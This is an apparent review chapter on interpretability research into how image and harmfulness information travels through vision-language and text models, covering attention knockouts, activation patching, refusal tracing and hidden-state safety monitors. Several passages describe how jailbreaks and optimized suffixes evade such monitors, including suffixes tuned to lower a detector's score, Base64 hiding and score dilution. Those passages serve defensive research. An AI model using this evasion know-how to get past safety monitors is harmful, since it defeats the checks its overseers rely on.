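Newer models can answer correctly when the last token is blocked from attending to the visual tokens, even on tasks where they normally use this direct route. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* by combining knockouts with activation patching. They compared the direct route with a text route, in which the question's tokens collect the visual information first. The tasks were to name an object, to say where one object is relative to another, and to say where an object is in the picture.

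In the patching experiment, the researchers ran the same question with two pictures that required different answers. They inserted the question's hidden states from one run into the other at every layer. The model was relying on the text route if its answer changed to match the inserted states, and on the visual tokens if its answer still matched the picture.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-4B. The first column of numbers gives the share of answers that followed the inserted question tokens. The other columns give the percentage-point change in accuracy when the researchers blocked a route in all layers.

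| Task and images | Followed question tokens | Last token blocked from image | Question blocked from image | Last token blocked from question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming, drawn shapes | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Naming, natural images | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Relations, drawn shapes | 98.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Relations, natural images | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Location, drawn shapes | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
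| Location, natural images | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

Patching shows that the model normally uses the direct route from the visual tokens to the last token when it names objects. But blocking attention along that route didn't impair object naming, so an experimenter with only the knockout result would have wrongly concluded that the last token doesn't use the visual tokens.

Salazar and colleagues attribute this to a second copy of the picture's information in the question's tokens. When they replaced the picture with random noise and inserted the question's hidden states from a normal run, the model still ranked the correct answer first in 82 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the task and images. The question's tokens therefore contained the information in the normal run, even in the naming task, where the model did not rely on them.

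This kind of redundancy exists before the experimenter intervenes. Self-repair is a change in later computation that the intervention triggers, like the backup components that Heimersheim and Nanda describe. Salazar and colleagues note that backups in text-only models usually compensate only in part, whereas the vision-language models they studied kept nearly all their accuracy. A knockout alone can't distinguish redundancy from self-repair, since the output stays the same in both cases. And if the block covers only some layers, the last token may get the missing information in later layers.

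The blocks also left some routes open, because Salazar and colleagues did not block the template tokens or the markers around the image. This may explain why blocking attention from the question to the image lowered the score on relations in natural images by 34.9 points, while blocking attention from the last token to the question lowered it by only 1.5. If the information went from the image to the question and straight on to the last token, both drops should have been large. The researchers suggest that it may have passed through the special tokens, or that the model switched back to the direct route, but they did not test which.

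The route depended on the form of the prompt as well as the task. When the prompt listed the possible answers, the text route became important for naming objects too. Rewording a question did not change the main route if the task and answer format stayed the same. The Qwen3-VL models with 8 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern as the smaller one.

### When a block does damage

A large drop in performance is also hard to interpret, because blocking attention can disrupt the model even if the blocked position did not hold the information the task requires.

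Endy and colleagues found that GPT-2 and nearly all the Llama 3 and Mistral models they tested got worse at recalling facts when the last token could not attend to the first. The Mamba models showed no such dependence. A common explanation is that softmax attention weights must add up to one, so models learn to put unneeded weight on the first token. In a chat prompt, that token is part of the template and contains no information about the request, but blocking attention to it could still change whether a model refuses.

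Something similar may have happened in Chameleon-7B. Its last visual token received 66 to 86 percent of the attention from text to image in the middle and final layers, but Serra and colleagues found almost no information in that token about what the image showed. Blocking this token alone lowered the Flickr30k score from 0.34 to 0.20, and blocking all the visual tokens lowered it to 0.17. Most of the loss from blocking all the visual tokens may therefore come from disturbing the attention weights rather than from hiding the image.

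With the visual tokens blocked, Pixtral and VILA-U still scored 0.37 and 0.39 on VQAv2, probably because a model can guess many answers from the question. LLaVA-OneVision and Janus scored 0.00. A model that only lacked the picture should sometimes guess right, so the block probably disrupted those two models' ability to answer at all.

The complete failure in Kaduri and colleagues' experiment looks similar. When the request's tokens could not attend to the image, InternVL2 produced apologies, in one case repeating "I'm sorry" over and over. In another case, the output was a statement that it had no access to visual content, although the answer's tokens could still attend to the image. The failure shows that the model needs something from the request's tokens, but this could be a signal that an image is present rather than a summary of its contents.

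The apologies could also cause errors in experiments on refusal. One of them included the words "I can't help you with that request", and researchers often detect refusals by searching for such phrases. With this method, they would count a damaged model's output as a refusal on safety grounds.

LLaVA-1.5 provides the most direct evidence that the damage from blocking attention does not reveal the route a model normally uses. The model named drawn shapes with 100 percent accuracy, and Salazar and colleagues' patching suggested that it used the direct route. Blocking attention from the question's tokens to the image reduced accuracy to 24.5 percent, the same as without a picture, even though the direct route remained open. The same block did not reduce accuracy in Qwen3-VL or InternVL3.5.

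Knockouts can even improve an answer. In Mamba-1, blocking information flow from the last token to itself in the final nine layers raised the probability of the correct fact to nearly 1. Endy and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it.

### A gateway token as a place to monitor

These experiments show how information about capitals, company owners, animals, shapes and positions travels, but none of them measured a safety concept. Information about harmfulness may travel differently, and the knockouts on safety verdicts, covered later, test this more directly.

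If a model did pass information about hazards through a gateway, a monitor could read one hidden state per image instead of, in Emu3, those of more than 1,000 visual tokens. The patching results suggest that the model would actually use this state. But the end-of-image token comes before the request, so, like the visual tokens, it cannot reflect what the user asks about the picture. Serra and colleagues warn that small changes to a single token could strongly alter the output, which makes the gateway a convenient target for an attacker. Fine-tuning can also create other routes, so a developer would have to repeat the tests after further training.

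Many models have no such position. Serra and colleagues found no gateway in four models built on pretrained language models. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, which Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues used in their safety experiments, are also built on such models.

If several positions each hold a full copy of a concept, a monitor that only reads can use any of them under normal conditions. This redundancy is a bigger problem for a developer who wants to remove a dangerous concept at one position, because the model may use another copy.

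It also means that a monitor can read a copy of the concept that the model doesn't use. In their patching experiment, Salazar and colleagues replaced the hidden states of the question tokens with those from a picture of a different shape, and Qwen3-VL still named the shape in the actual picture every time. A monitor on the question tokens would have reported the wrong shape. Creating this mismatch required direct access to the hidden states, and it is not known whether an attacker could produce one with an ordinary image or prompt.

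## Patching hidden states one position at a time in text models

In activation patching, the experimenter replaces the hidden state at one position and measures how much the output changes. This can show what information normally passes between positions, whereas an attention knockout only blocks it from passing.

### From three runs to one number

The two prompts should have the same number of tokens and differ as little as possible, like "How to make a bomb at home" and "How to make a cake at home". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) divides the procedure into three runs. In the first, the model processes the "bomb" prompt and the experimenter saves its hidden states. In the second, the model processes the "cake" prompt to provide a baseline. In the third, the model processes the "cake" prompt again, but the experimenter replaces one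 hidden state, for example the one at position 9 (" at") after layer 12, with the saved state from the "bomb" run.

The model then computes layers 13 and above as usual. Attention in those layers can carry the effect of the patch to positions 10 to 15, while the causal mask leaves positions 1 to 8 unchanged. The "bomb" prompt is the donor, and the "cake" prompt is the recipient.

Leong and colleagues define the indirect effect of a patch as the change it causes in some outcome measure m:

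indirect effect = m(patched recipient) − m(recipient)

The effect is indirect because the text stays the same and only an intermediate state changes. Its size depends on how much the two outputs differed in the first place, so researchers usually divide it by that difference:

normalized recovery = [m(patched recipient) − m(recipient)] / [m(donor) − m(recipient)]

Suppose the model refuses the "cake" prompt with probability 0.10 and the "bomb" prompt with probability 0.90, and that the patch raises the probability of refusing the "cake" prompt to 0.74. The indirect effect is 0.74 − 0.10 = 0.64. The two prompts' refusal probabilities differ by 0.80, so the recovery is 0.64/0.80 = 0.80. Recovery can fall below 0 if a patch moves the output away from the "bomb" prompt's value, or exceed 1 if it moves the output past that value.

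*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) applies the same formula but measures the outcome as the difference in logits between the most likely refusal token and the most likely compliance token, rather than as a probability. A logit is the score a model gives a candidate token before softmax turns scores into probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this kind of measure. Raising a token's logit by 2 can add 1 percentage point to its probability or 40, depending on the starting probability, so measuring probabilities exaggerates the effect of patches that act when the probability is near 50%.

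The choice of measure can change which positions look important. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL on prompts about facts and compared the effect at the subject's last token with the effect at its middle tokens. The last token's effect was 4.33 times as large when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference.

### Direction, breadth and depth

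Inserting hidden states from a harmful prompt into a run on a harmless one tests whether those states are sufficient to cause a refusal, and the reverse tests whether the refusal depends on them. If information about harmfulness passes from "bomb" to "home" to the final input token, inserting the right state at any of these positions can cause a refusal. The sufficiency test therefore identifies all three positions but doesn't show at which one the model judged the request harmful.

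Patching several positions together can remove a refusal that patching a single position does not. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) found that rewriting statements as questions lowered refusals from 29.6 to 8.3 percent across 108 matched sets of prompts. The researchers then took seven statements that a 64-layer model refused and replaced some of their hidden states with those from the corresponding questions. Replacing the state at the punctuation mark never removed the refusal. Replacing the state at the final position removed it in four cases at layers 51 to 54 and in five at layer 55. Replacing the states at all 22 positions from the punctuation mark to the end of the prompt removed it in all seven.

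The last result may be less informative than it looks. If a statement and its question differ only from the punctuation mark onward, the causal mask makes all earlier states identical, so replacing the later ones recreates the run on the question. The partial success of patching the final position is more informative, because it shows that the state there did not always determine the answer, even this late in the network. One reason is that this state fixes only the first token of the answer. To produce later tokens, the model also attends to the rest of the prompt, where the statement's states remain.

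Patches can also be too small to show an effect. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) patches the output of one attention head at the final token, and this output is a small part of what a layer adds to the hidden state. Patching the most effective heads turned 3 of 49 mistaken refusals of harmless requests into compliance. Patching did not reverse any of 10 refusals of harmful requests. The paper interprets this as evidence that refusal is distributed over many layers. But the experiment counted only complete reversals, so it would have missed a head that contributed a tenth of the refusal.

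Many experiments patch a window of neighbouring layers at once. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that patching windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers produced peaks 1.40 to 1.75 times as high as those obtained by summing single-layer effects. They suggest that a window keeps the recipient's own information from flowing back in between the patched layers, or that several layers jointly perform a step that no single layer can. A peak found with a three-layer window therefore describes the combined effect of those layers.

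### From the harmful word to the end of the prompt

In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used patching to follow refusal through a prompt. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they copied hidden states from "How to make a bomb?" into "How to make a cake?" one position at a time, with each patch covering three layers. For each patch, they measured how strongly the model favoured the words "I'm sorry" and whether it went on to refuse.

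Patches before the harmful word had no effect, as the causal mask guarantees. Patches at "bomb" caused refusals in the early and middle layers. Patches at the question mark that follows had almost no effect in the early layers but the strongest effect of all in the middle ones. The effect then weakened over the next few tokens and partly returned at the final input token.

To check the pattern on other prompts, Hu and colleagues aligned 40 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts by the position of the harmful word and measured how often each patch caused a refusal. Patching again caused refusals most often just after the word. At positions farther from the word, patching worked in deeper layers, as one would expect if the model passes the concept along the sequence. The larger Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar path on three prompts about hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi, pornography and car theft.

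A further experiment with 160 pairs compared patching the position just after the harmful word with patching the final input token. In Llama-3.2-3B, patching the position after the harmful word caused refusals in slightly more than 60 percent of cases at the best layer, and patching the final token did so in about 30 percent. When the researchers patched six neighbouring tokens instead of one, patching at the final position caused slightly more refusals than patching at the earlier one. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overlap, because in short prompts the last six tokens include the position just after the harmful word. For example, Qwen's template adds five tokens after the question mark in "How to make a bomb?", so the last six tokens start at the question mark.

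The lower figure for the final token needs explaining, since after the last layer that position alone determines the next token. Hu and colleagues counted only full refusals, and some of their patches made the model begin with "I'm" but continue with "happy" instead of "sorry". A very late patch at the final input token should have this effect, because it changes the first word of the answer but leaves the "cake" states unchanged when the model generates the second. The measure therefore gives higher scores to patches that change states the model can still use for later tokens.

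Hu and colleagues call the position after the harmful word the "refusal onset" and argue that the model constructs its refusal there. The bomb and cake pair cannot establish this, because the question mark is also the last instruction token, where other work, covered in a later section, finds harmfulness represented separately from refusal. The Wi-Fi prompt favours their interpretation, because "hack" is mid-sentence and the effect spreads to the words after it. But inserting states only tests sufficiency, as they acknowledge, so a state that only passed later positions the information that the prompt is about a bomb would also pass the test.

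### A detector built on the path

If the strongest signal lies in the middle of the request, a monitor that reads only the last token may miss it. Hu and colleagues therefore built SALO, a detector that takes as input the hidden states at every position in about ten middle layers. It slides small learned filters over this grid of layers and positions, each covering three neighbouring layers and two, three or five neighbouring tokens. It keeps each filter's highest response anywhere in the prompt, and a final linear layer turns these maxima into a score.

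They trained SALO on about 5,500 prompts, after removing known jailbreaks and anything longer than 400 tokens. They set the alarm threshold using XSTest, a test set with many harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so that 10 percent of its safe prompts triggered an alarm. They used the same threshold for all attacks.

Across Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, SALO detected 98 to 99 percent of plain harmful requests, 85 to 97 percent of jailbreaks with optimized suffixes, and at least 98.8 percent of two other kinds of jailbreak. In prefilling attacks, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. AutoDAN searches for fluent text that makes the model comply. The table compares detection rates, in percent, for different detectors on Llama-3.1-8B.

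| Detector | Plain requests | Prefilling | Optimized suffixes | AutoDAN | AUROC on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALO | 98.3 | 98.8 | 85.4 | 100.0 | 0.948 |
| SALO with averages instead of maxima | 92.7 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 0.0 | 0.902 |
| Linear probe | 93.4 | 87.3 | 64.2 | 98.8 | 0.949 |
| Direction at the last token | 13.3 | 16.9 | 0.4 | 18.0 | 0.902 |
| Direction on the average of all tokens | 31.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.488 |

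The second row supports the idea that the signal occupies few positions. Averaging over a prompt dilutes the signal, and the detector then misses every AutoDAN prompt. The detector in the last row flagged every jailbreak, but its AUROC was no better than chance and it missed two thirds of the plain requests, so it probably responded to something other than harm.

The poor results from the direction at the last token are weaker evidence against reading that position. The direction missed 87 percent of plain harmful requests, but Llama refuses 97 percent of them without any detector, so the model clearly represents the harm somewhere. The direction also ranked the prompts in XSTest fairly well. Its misses may come more from the simple readout and the fixed threshold than from a lack of information at the last token. On Qwen, the ordinary linear probe scored 83 percent on suffixes, compared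 with 88 percent for SALO, and did slightly better than SALO on AutoDAN.

A false-alarm rate of 10 percent would be high for a live service. Hu and colleagues expect a much lower rate on ordinary traffic, where fewer harmless prompts sound dangerous, but they note that their fixed threshold does not replace testing on that traffic.

They also attacked SALO directly. For 70 harmful prompts, they optimized suffixes against Qwen2.5-7B to both elicit a harmful answer and lower SALO's score. Detection fell from 98.6 to 84.3 percent, but harmful answers also fell, from 25.7 to 7 percent, because many suffixes that evaded detection also obscured the request. With one such suffix, the model treated a request about manipulating financial markets as a question about "pylint", a programming tool named in the suffix. Only one prompt, a request for a review of a product the writer had never used, produced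 a harmful answer that SALO did not detect.

The search ran for only 50 steps and weighted evasion heavily. A longer search with a different weighting might find suffixes that evade SALO and keep the request intact, so these numbers are a minimum for what an attacker could achieve.

SALO also cannot detect what the model does not recognize. If a prompt hides a request in an encoding such as Base64 and the model fails to decode it, the states that SALO looks for may never form. Hu and colleagues recommend decoding such input before it reaches the model. They have not tested whether the same band of layers works in models with 70 billion parameters or more.

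### What a suffix cannot change

Hu and colleagues base much of their case for SALO on the causal mask. If an attacker appends a suffix to "How to make a bomb", the suffix does not change the hidden states at those five words in any layer. It may suppress the refusal at the final input token, but it cannot erase the signs of harm in those earlier states.

This is certain as a statement about hidden states, but it gives less protection than it seems to, because many jailbreaks don't leave the request first and unchanged. A role-play prompt puts a story before the request, so the states at the request's tokens can reflect the story. Other attacks rewrite the request itself. SALO still detected nearly all AutoDAN prompts, but this must be due to the signal's robustness, since the mask guarantees nothing there.

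A suffix can change the score even when it leaves the request's hidden states unchanged, because SALO also processes the suffix's positions. The suffix cannot lower a filter's maximum below its value on the request, but it can raise it. If the final linear layer gives that filter a negative weight, a higher maximum makes the prompt look safer. A monitor that averages over positions is more vulnerable, because harmless text dilutes the request's contribution to the average.

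A monitor could close this gap by scoring each position separately and taking the highest score. Neither a suffix nor harmless context added after the request could then lower the result below the request's own score. The inability of harmless context to lower the score probably contributed to the false alarms from Doda's maximum.

### Template tokens as a source for the final token

Leong and colleagues looked at the other end of the prompt. They compared harmful requests with harmless ones of the same token length in six models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, and measured attention from the final input token. On harmful requests, many attention heads shifted their attention from the instruction to the template tokens. One head in Llama-3-8B attended to the word "tea" in a harmless request, but to "assistant" in the template when the request was harmful.

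Averaged over all heads in that model, attention to the instruction fell by 0.05 and attention to the template rose by 0.045. Llama-2-7B was an exception. Its attention to the instruction fell by 0.178, but attention to the template rose by only 0.025, while attention to the first token rose by 0.150. Models often put unneeded attention on the first token, so many of these heads were probably not retrieving anything.

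Attention weights alone don't show that the model uses what it attends to, so the researchers patched value vectors, which are what a position contributes to those that attend to it. In runs on harmful requests, they inserted value vectors from harmless requests at either all instruction tokens or all template tokens except the last. They measured the effect with a compliance score, which projects the final token's hidden state after the last layer onto the direction from refused harmful requests to accepted harmless ones. A probe along this direction separated the two groups with 98.7 percent accuracy.

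Leong and colleagues first ranked the attention heads by how much each mattered when both the instruction and the template were patched, then patched increasing numbers of heads in that order. Patching a few heads in the template moved the score far toward compliance. The same heads had little effect in the instruction, and in most models a large gap remained however many heads were added. They conclude that safety decisions are anchored in the template. They also found that altering template states while a model writes its answer makes it comply with many harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

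Successful jailbreaks seem to act on the same positions. At every template token in Llama-3-8B, they reduced the share of hidden states that probes classified as harmful. When a jailbreak failed, the share at the last template positions started low but rose sharply in the middle layers.

Leong and colleagues propose a defence that extends the safety check beyond the template. They take a harmfulness direction from a template token in a middle layer and project the hidden state of each answer token onto it as the model generates the answer. If the projection exceeds a threshold, they add the direction to the hidden state, which pushes the model toward refusing. The table gives the success rates of three attacks. AIM is a handwritten role-play prompt, AmpleGCG is a model trained to produce suffixes, and PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request until it works.

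| Model | Attack | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | AIM | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | AmpleGCG | 62.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | PAIR | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | AIM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | AmpleGCG | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | PAIR | 56.6% | 16.2% |

Because the direction transfers from the template to the answer, a monitor can keep checking for harm while the model generates its answer. An attack that hides the harm from the template tokens still has to produce harmful text, which the same direction can detect. The success rates don't measure how often the defence would interrupt harmless answers.

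### One patch at the final input token

*SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, October 2026), a study of models that skip some layers to save computation, patched only the last position. The recipient was a request for a tutorial that teaches developers to find and repair authentication vulnerabilities, and the donor was a request for one that teaches attackers to exploit them. Li and Harris copied the donor's hidden state at the final input token after layer 16 into the recipient's run, then let the model continue without further changes.

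The unpatched model wrote the tutorial. The patched model began, "I am not capable of providing tutorials", and then outlined how developers can find and repair the vulnerabilities. So the patch introduced a refusal without changing the task. Inserting the recipient's own state reproduced the original answer exactly, and inserting a random vector of the same length did not cause a refusal.

This result comes from a single pair of prompts, and the model refused only weakly. But it addresses a problem with the bomb and cake experiments, where a patch might cause a refusal just by making the model treat the request as one about bombs. Here the subject stayed the same and only the willingness to help changed.

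Li and Harris also found that a model may answer a prompt even when its harmfulness is detectable at this position. A probe on the final input token after layer 16 separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946. Yet 62 of 200 harmful prompts that scored as harmful at layer 20 received harmful answers. In a few cases, skipping or running one later layer reversed the outcome.

### Do the two main studies conflict?

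Hu and colleagues find the strongest effect just after the harmful word and describe the effect at the end of the prompt as a weaker copy. Leong and colleagues find that the template matters far more than the instruction. The two groups ran different experiments, however, and Leong and colleagues also ran a second one that is more similar to Hu and colleagues'.

| | Hu and colleagues | Leong and colleagues, main experiment | Leong and colleagues, second experiment |
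|---|---|---|---|
| What they replaced | Hidden states | Value vectors in selected heads | Hidden states |
| Where | One position at a time, whole prompt | All of the instruction, or the template without its last token | One template token at a time |
| Direction | Harmful into harmless | Harmless into harmful | Harmful into harmless |
| Outcome | Probability of "I'm sorry", full refusals | Compliance score | Compliance score, reversed |

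In the main experiment, Leong and colleagues changed what the final token reads from each region after the template tokens had already processed the real, harmful instruction. If the template tokens had copied information about harm by then, replacing the instruction's values could not remove it from them. The result therefore shows that the final token gets its information about harm mostly from the template, but not that the model first recognizes the harm there.

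Both results are therefore consistent with information about harm passing from the harmful word, through the tokens after it and the template, to the final token. Hu and colleagues insert harmful states and can trigger a refusal from an early point on this path. Leong and colleagues remove harmful states at the last step and find that only the last point before the final token still matters.

A second experiment by Leong and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They inserted harmful states at single template tokens, and the effects were strongest in the middle layers and before the last position. They also tried the bomb and cake prompts in Gemma-2-2B with a quotation mark after the request, and the quotation mark had a considerable effect in the middle layers. Hu and colleagues found the same at the question mark. They interpret it as the place where refusal begins, whereas Leong and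 colleagues see it as an extension of the template, because models tend to store information at punctuation marks. Neither study's prompts can distinguish these interpretations, because the punctuation mark directly follows the harmful word. A prompt with several ordinary words between the harmful word and the final punctuation mark would distinguish them.

Hu and colleagues report that the effect weakens between its peak and the final token, but Leong and colleagues find strong effects in that stretch, which includes most of the template. The two studies use different models and measure different outcomes. A patch can move a continuous score most of the way toward refusal without producing a single complete refusal.

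The model uses the template positions in this relay, so a monitor restricted to them reads a signal that carries some information about what the model is about to do. However, successful jailbreaks disturb this same stage. A suffix cannot alter the request's own tokens, which come earlier, but harm that the model represents there may never affect the answer.

### What else a patch carries

Patching a hidden state transfers every difference between the two prompts that the state contains, including unintended ones. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in states from a prompt about the Louvre shows where the model handles the landmark, while patching in states from an Italian translation shows where it handles the language. "Bomb" and "cake" differ in subject as well as harmfulness, so a refusal alone doesn't show which difference the patch transferred.

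Leong and colleagues matched their requests only in length, so the two requests in a pair differ in nearly everything else. In one patched run, the model answered a request for tips on violence with "A simple math problem!" before returning to the request, and they suspect that content from the donor request leaked in. Averaging over many pairs reduces the effect of such leaks, but it doesn't remove a difference that all the pairs share. If every harmless request in a set is also more ordinary or more politely worded than its harmful counterpart, the patch transfers that difference too.

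Some researchers add random noise to the key word instead of choosing a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda found that noise produced peaks in GPT-2 XL two to five times as high as those produced by replacing the word with a similar one. The noise also disrupted attention heads that kept working normally when the word was replaced, so Zhang and Nanda recommend using real words wherever possible.

### States that no prompt produces

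After Hu and colleagues' patch, the question mark has the state of a bomb request while the word before it still has the state of "cake". No ordinary prompt produces this combination, so the model's response to it might reveal little about how the model normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that several common interventions produce states outside a model's usual range. Often this is harmless, because later layers ignore the unusual part of the state. But the unusual part can also produce the expected output by activating a pathway that ordinary inputs never use.

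It is hard to say how often that happens, since nobody knows the true mechanism in a real model. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) got around this by planting hidden pathways in four language models and checking which interventions used them. The distance between a patched state and natural ones was a poor warning sign. It worked better to force later neurons back into their usual range and see whether the effect disappeared.

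They then applied this test to models without planted pathways, on simple tasks such as choosing "is" or "are". In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on unusual activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 percent for one method, an automated search that they had barred from using the directions the model uses. Copying a whole hidden state is much less targeted than such a search and leaves less room to exploit an unusual pathway. The test misses pathways in which each neuron stays in its normal range and only the combination is unusual, and nobody has yet applied it to refusal.

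### Tracing a concept does not show where to edit it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether a location found by patching is also the best place to change a model, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they added noise to the subject's tokens and restored the original MLP outputs in windows of five layers to measure how much each layer contributed to recovering the right answer. Separately, they used the editing method ROME to rewrite the fact by changing the weights of one layer.

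Edits generally did not work better in the layers where restoring outputs had a larger effect. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for the individual fact raised this to 94.8 percent.

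Part of the explanation may be that ROME works at almost any layer, achieving over 96 percent of the possible change in every layer tested except the last. A fact therefore doesn't have to pass through a layer for an edit there to override it. Tracing follows information during one run, whereas an edit adds a new influence that only has to be strong enough to change the output.

Hase and colleagues compared layers in experiments on facts, but the same gap could exist across token positions for safety concepts. If a developer finds that the harmfulness signal peaks just after the dangerous word, that position is a promising place to read it. The developer would still have to intervene there to learn whether strengthening the signal makes the model refuse more reliably.

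## Tracing safety verdicts that depend on an image and a request

The word "bomb" makes the request "How to make a bomb at home" harmful, whereas the answer to "Can I cross now?" depends on the traffic light in the picture. To judge the second request, a model has to combine information from the image and the text. If the image comes first, the causal mask allows this only at positions after the image. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues traced where this happens by applying patching, attention knockout, steering and a linear probe to the same pairs of inputs, so the results are directly comparable.

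### Pairs that differ in one word or one region

The researchers built a benchmark called SSU-Bench ("Safe + Safe → Unsafe"). Two annotators checked that every image and every request in it is harmless on its own.

In the 57 text pairs, the image stays the same and one word of the request changes. With an image of a railing at a cliff edge, asking to stand behind the railing is safe, but asking to stand beyond it is not. In the 60 image pairs, the request stays the same and one region of the image changes, such as a traffic light turning red or a crack appearing in a helmet. The researchers pasted the edited region into the safe image, so the two images are identical everywhere else. The region covers a median of 2.65 percent of the image.

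Each image pair also has a perception question about the edit, such as "Is the traffic light red?" If a model answers this question correctly but gives the wrong safety verdict, the error is not due to missing visual information.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. A system message told each model to act as a safety classifier and to answer "Yes" if the combination of image and request was safe and "No" if it was unsafe. The researchers computed the verdict from the logits of these two words at the final input token:

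z = logit("Yes") − logit("No")

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 2 gives a P(safe) of 0.88, and a z of −2 gives 0.12. A model judges a pair correctly if P(safe) is above 0.5 for the safe input and below 0.5 for the unsafe one.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text pairs judged correctly (of 57) | 43 | 39 | 28 |
| Text pairs judged correctly without the image | 23 | 16 | 10 |
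| Image pairs judged correctly (of 60) | 28 | 15 | 23 |
| Image pairs with both perception answers correct | 51 | 48 | 48 |
| Unsafe images judged safe | 24 | 39 | 15 |
| Of these, perception answer correct | 19 | 30 | 12 |

The causal experiments used only pairs that the model judged correctly, since a patch cannot restore a verdict that the model never reached. The stages described next therefore come only from correct judgements.

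### From the evidence to the final token

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues call the changed word or region the "evidence". They copied hidden states from the safe input into the run on the unsafe input, one layer at a time, and measured how much this restored the safe verdict.

Patching the changed word in the first layers restored the verdict almost completely, with a peak recovery of 0.99 to 1.02. It had to, because the inputs differ only in that word. The image pairs are more informative because the vision encoder may already have spread the edit to other image patches. The table gives the mean recovery over the layers before the verdict reaches the final input token.

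| Patched visual tokens | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited region | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Random tokens, same number | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Everything outside the region | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| All visual tokens | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

The edited region makes up only 4 to 6 percent of the visual tokens, so each of its tokens has far more influence than a token elsewhere. But in InternVL3, the visual tokens outside the region together restored more of the verdict than those inside it. Information about the hazard is concentrated in the hazard's own patches but also present elsewhere in the image, as in the removal experiments on ordinary objects.

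In later layers, patching the evidence had less and less effect, and patching the text after it had more. This text includes the rest of the request and the template tokens, but not the final input token. Patching it gave a peak recovery of 0.52 to 0.79 for text pairs and 0.59 to 0.94 for image pairs. In an image pair, this text is the same in both inputs, so its hidden states can differ only because attention has brought in information from the image. These figures come from patching all of this text at once, so they don't separate the effect of the request's words from that of the template tokens, which Leong and colleagues found important in text models.

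The last stage begins abruptly at what the researchers call the handoff layer, the first layer where patching the final input token restores more than 0.5 of the verdict on average. Patching restored an average of 0.01 to 0.03 of the verdict in earlier layers and 0.91 to 0.96 from the handoff layer on. For text pairs, the handoff layer was layer 45 of 64 in Qwen2.5-VL, 19 of 28 in InternVL3 and 26 of 48 in Gemma-3. For image pairs, it was layer 44, 18 and 26, respectively.

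The verdict thus arrives within a few layers, at 54 to 70 percent of the model's depth. The layer is nearly the same whether a word or a picture region determines the verdict. Individual pairs followed the average closely, with 153 of 160 crossing the 0.5 mark within one layer of the model's handoff layer.

This timing is not specific to safety. When the researchers asked the perception questions about the same pictures, the answer reached the final input token at layers 44, 20 and 26.

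### Which connections the verdict needs

Patching shows where the verdict is at each layer. To find out how it moves, the researchers blocked attention in windows of eight, four or six layers, depending on the model, and measured how much of the difference in z between the safe and unsafe inputs remained.

| Blocked connection | Text pairs: gap remaining | Image pairs: gap remaining |
|---|---|---|
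| Final input token from the evidence | at least 92% | at least 92% |
| Text after the evidence from the evidence | 55–70% | 24–56% |
| Final input token from the text after the evidence | 18–51% | 32–73% |

For image pairs, "the evidence" means all visual tokens. The figures in the last two rows are for the windows where the block had the largest effect or that contained the handoff layer. Blocking the final input token from attending to the image in all layers at once still left at least 92 percent of the gap.

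The verdict therefore seems to move in two steps, first from the evidence to the text after it, then from that text to the final input token. Much of the second step depends on a few attention heads. The researchers chose the 20 most important heads using half of the text pairs. On the other half, blocking these heads removed 33 to 59 percent of the gap, while blocking 20 random heads removed 2 to 9 percent. Of the top 20 heads for text pairs, 12 to 16 were also among the top 20 for image pairs.

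Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found a similar route for ordinary questions about pictures. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking the question from attending to the image in the lowest layers cut the probability of the correct answer by about 60 percent on average. Blocking the last position from attending to the question in the middle layers also clearly lowered that probability. Blocking the last position from attending to the image made little difference in most of the six tasks.

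When LLaVA 1.5 identifies objects, its last token gets part of its information directly from the image. Neo and colleagues blocked that token from attending to an object's image tokens and their neighbours in all layers, and performance on 100 questions such as "What is on the bed?" fell to 67 percent of its normal level.

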